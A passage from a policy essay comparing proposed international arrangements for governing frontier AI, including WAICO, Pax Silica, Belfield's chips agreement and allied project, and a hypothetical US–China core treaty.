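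No government would oppose WAICO's aim of making AI beneficial, safe and fair, but inspectors could not measure progress towards it. SESEC reported after the signing that the organisation had not settled its leadership and governance. Those decisions will show whether China is practising the restraint that Ikenberry describes. WAICO will give smaller members real influence if they can outvote China on matters it cares about. Otherwise, it may do more to build support for China than to limit its power.

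Xi also used the occasion to criticise American policy. InfoCom's *Συμφωνία 29 χωρών για νέο οργανισμό διεθνούς συνεργασίας στην AI* (2026) reports that he opposed stretching the idea of national security in AI and placing one country's security above others'. China and the United States are thus each gathering partners, but neither has asked its partners to accept limits on frontier AI.

### Belfield's four institutions

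Haydn Belfield of the University of Cambridge tries to combine a wide agreement with a small one in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*. Governments would first require domestic developers to report very large training runs, assess their risks and submit the finished systems to independent tests. An International AI Agency would harmonise these rules, check that states enforced them and promote access to AI's benefits.

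A Secure Chips Agreement would help enforce the agency's standards. Members would refuse to export large quantities of the most advanced chips to any state that the agency had not found compliant. A state could regain access by improving its rules. Belfield adds that stockpiling would be little help because chips soon become obsolete. The agreement would cover less than 1 per cent of high-end chips and would not affect ordinary computers.

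The fourth institution would be much more exclusive. The United States, its democratic allies and leading companies would build frontier AI in a joint project, using data centres on American soil. Belfield compares this to the F-35 fighter programme, in which allies share the costs and receive access according to what they contribute. Participants could use the models remotely, or licensed organisations in their countries could run copies under supervision. If the project went well, manufacturers might eventually sell the newest chips only to the project.

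Belfield ranks this project above company and national projects on five of seven criteria, including safety and legitimacy, but last on feasibility. He expects Washington to make the decisions after consulting the allies, who could object or withdraw. The allies control much of the chip supply chain, so they could threaten to build a rival project without the United States. But Belfield doubts that this threat would be very credible, because Japan, South Korea and Taiwan rely on American protection against China.

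China would remain outside the project, and probably outside the agency too. Belfield argues that an allied project might still frighten China less than a purely American one, since Washington would find it hard to plan a surprise attack without so many partners noticing. The project could also let rivals inspect some of its work. This argument is plausible, but the allies would have a strong interest in keeping the lead they had paid for. Chinese leaders who already regard export controls as a blockade might see the project as a permanent one.

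American policy has also moved away from Belfield's starting point. When Belfield wrote in September 2024, an executive order required American developers to report their largest training runs, but President Trump revoked it four months later. A serious incident might revive such rules, but governments would then need time to build the rest of the system. The International Atomic Energy Agency, Belfield's main model, took thirteen years to agree on its standard terms for inspections.

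| Arrangement | Members | Main duties | Who decides | Offer to states without frontier AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pax Silica | 25 signatories by August 2026, led by the United States | Cooperate on supply chains and protect sensitive technology | Each government | Investment, factories and easier trade |
| UN panel and Dialogue | 40 experts; a forum open to all UN members | None | The General Assembly appoints the experts | Scientific advice and a place to speak |
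| WAICO | 29 founders, including China and Russia, and eight later members | Cooperate on AI development and governance | Undecided in mid-2026 | Training and a formal role |
| Secure Chips Agreement (proposed) | States that meet common standards, probably without China | Regulate frontier AI and withhold chips from states that do not | Members, using the agency's findings | Permission to buy advanced chips |
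| Allied project (proposed) | The United States and democratic allies | Share costs and protect secrets | The United States, after consulting allies | Little, unless they are allies |

### What states without frontier AI want

Most countries have asked for the means to use AI and for a say in its rules. African governments meeting in Kigali in April 2025 proposed a $60bn fund for the continent's AI industry, with money from governments, companies and charities. In February 2026 UN Secretary-General António Guterres called for a global fund of $3bn to help developing countries acquire basic skills, data and computing power. At WAICO's launch he said that "every nation needs a seat at the table", according to Xinhua.

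The benefits now on offer to developing countries would not compensate a state for billions of dollars in lost growth, though these states are not yet being asked to give up any. Xi promised 5,000 places on AI courses and seminars for developing countries, and cooperation with the African Union, the Arab League and the Association of Southeast Asian Nations (InfoCom). If China shared the places equally among 130 developing countries, each would receive fewer than 40. CISS's *From Shanghai to the World* (2026), from a research centre at Tsinghua University in Beijing, puts more weight on WAICO as a way for these countries to be heard.

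Pax Silica can offer more money but is more selective about where it goes. The Philippines has proposed a 4,000-acre industrial centre for advanced electronics, which would be the first among the coalition's members. Philstar's *Greta Thunberg joins opposition to Pax Silica ahead of Philippines' signing* (2026) reports that the government expects to sign the framework agreement before the end of 2026. Critics fear that the project will damage the environment and displace farmers and fishermen. A later government could inherit an industrial centre that its voters dislike and an agreement they associate with it.

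Small states would get better terms if they bargained together. The Elcano Royal Institute's *Pax Silica* argues that even Europe, home of the chip-machine maker ASML, is in a weaker position because it lacks a united semiconductor policy. Belfield suggests that poorer countries might trade safeguards against the misuse of AI for a share of its benefits, but he leaves open how much bargaining power they have. Their bargaining power is greatest when two blocs compete for them. An agreement between Washington and Beijing could remove that advantage, so smaller states would have reason to demand firm benefits before endorsing one.

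### A US–China core with a wider membership

An intermediate design would put strict duties on the two leading powers and let other states join on easier terms. The United States and China would limit frontier training and inspect each other's data centres, much as they would under MIRI's draft agreement. Other members would register large chip shipments and promise not to host secret projects. In return they would receive access to AI systems, emergency help after an attack or failure, and a vote on how the organisation spent its money.

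This follows Gilligan's advice to give different states different duties, and it suits the way AI hardware is distributed. In 2025 the research organisation Epoch AI estimated that the United States had about three-quarters of the computing power in the AI clusters Epoch had identified, and China about 15 per cent. These two governments could therefore restrain most of the world's frontier training, and the other members would give up little.

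The design also reduces the number of states whose departure would end the agreement. Belfield's chip agreement relies on five chip-producing places: the United States, Taiwan, the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea. If each had an independent 2 per cent chance of leaving in any year, the chance that all five would still be members after ten years would be about 36 per cent. For a core of two, it would be about 67 per cent, whether or not other states joined or left. But rivals may be less reliable than allies. If the United States and China each had a 5 per cent chance of leaving in any year, the chance that both would still be members after ten years would also be only about 36 per cent. On this measure, including China is worthwhile only if the agreement can keep mutual suspicion fairly low.

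The United States and China would find it difficult to reach such a bargain, since they have so far agreed on little more than talks and a channel for reporting incidents. Their allies would also worry about a deal made without them. Japan might fear that Washington would reduce its military support in exchange for China accepting inspections, and Taiwan would have the most at stake.

Neither power would join if other members could vote to tighten the limits on the core. But letting those members vote only on small sums of aid would do little for the agreement's legitimacy. The Multilateral Fund for the ozone treaty offers a compromise, because its decisions can require a majority of donors and a majority of recipients. The same rule could cover aid, emergency help and the admission of new members, while the two powers kept control of inspections on their own territory.

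States in the middle would be harder to satisfy. France, India, South Korea and the United Arab Emirates have growing AI industries and might refuse a permanent place below the core. The agreement could give any state a seat in the core, along with the strict duties, once its computing power passed a published threshold. A state would then have some reason to declare its chips, but if it valued the freedom to train AI models more than the seat, it would hide them or stay just below the threshold.

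The Non-Proliferation Treaty has kept nearly all its members despite a similar inequality. The five recognised nuclear powers may keep their weapons for now but must negotiate in good faith towards disarmament. Many other members think the five have not done so, and their frustration helped produce the 2017 treaty banning nuclear weapons. These members stayed in the older treaty anyway, partly because it restrains their neighbours. Countries might find AI limits harder to tolerate, since most never wanted nuclear weapons but nearly all want economic growth.

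Finally, members would need to decide what happens if one of the two powers leaves. In 2017 the United States withdrew from a Pacific trade agreement it had signed with eleven other countries. The eleven suspended 22 provisions, many of which Washington had wanted, and went ahead without it. Britain joined them in 2024. They could still trade with one another on good terms whatever the United States did. The remaining members of an AI agreement would be in a worse position, because their own restraint would not protect them from the systems the departing power built.
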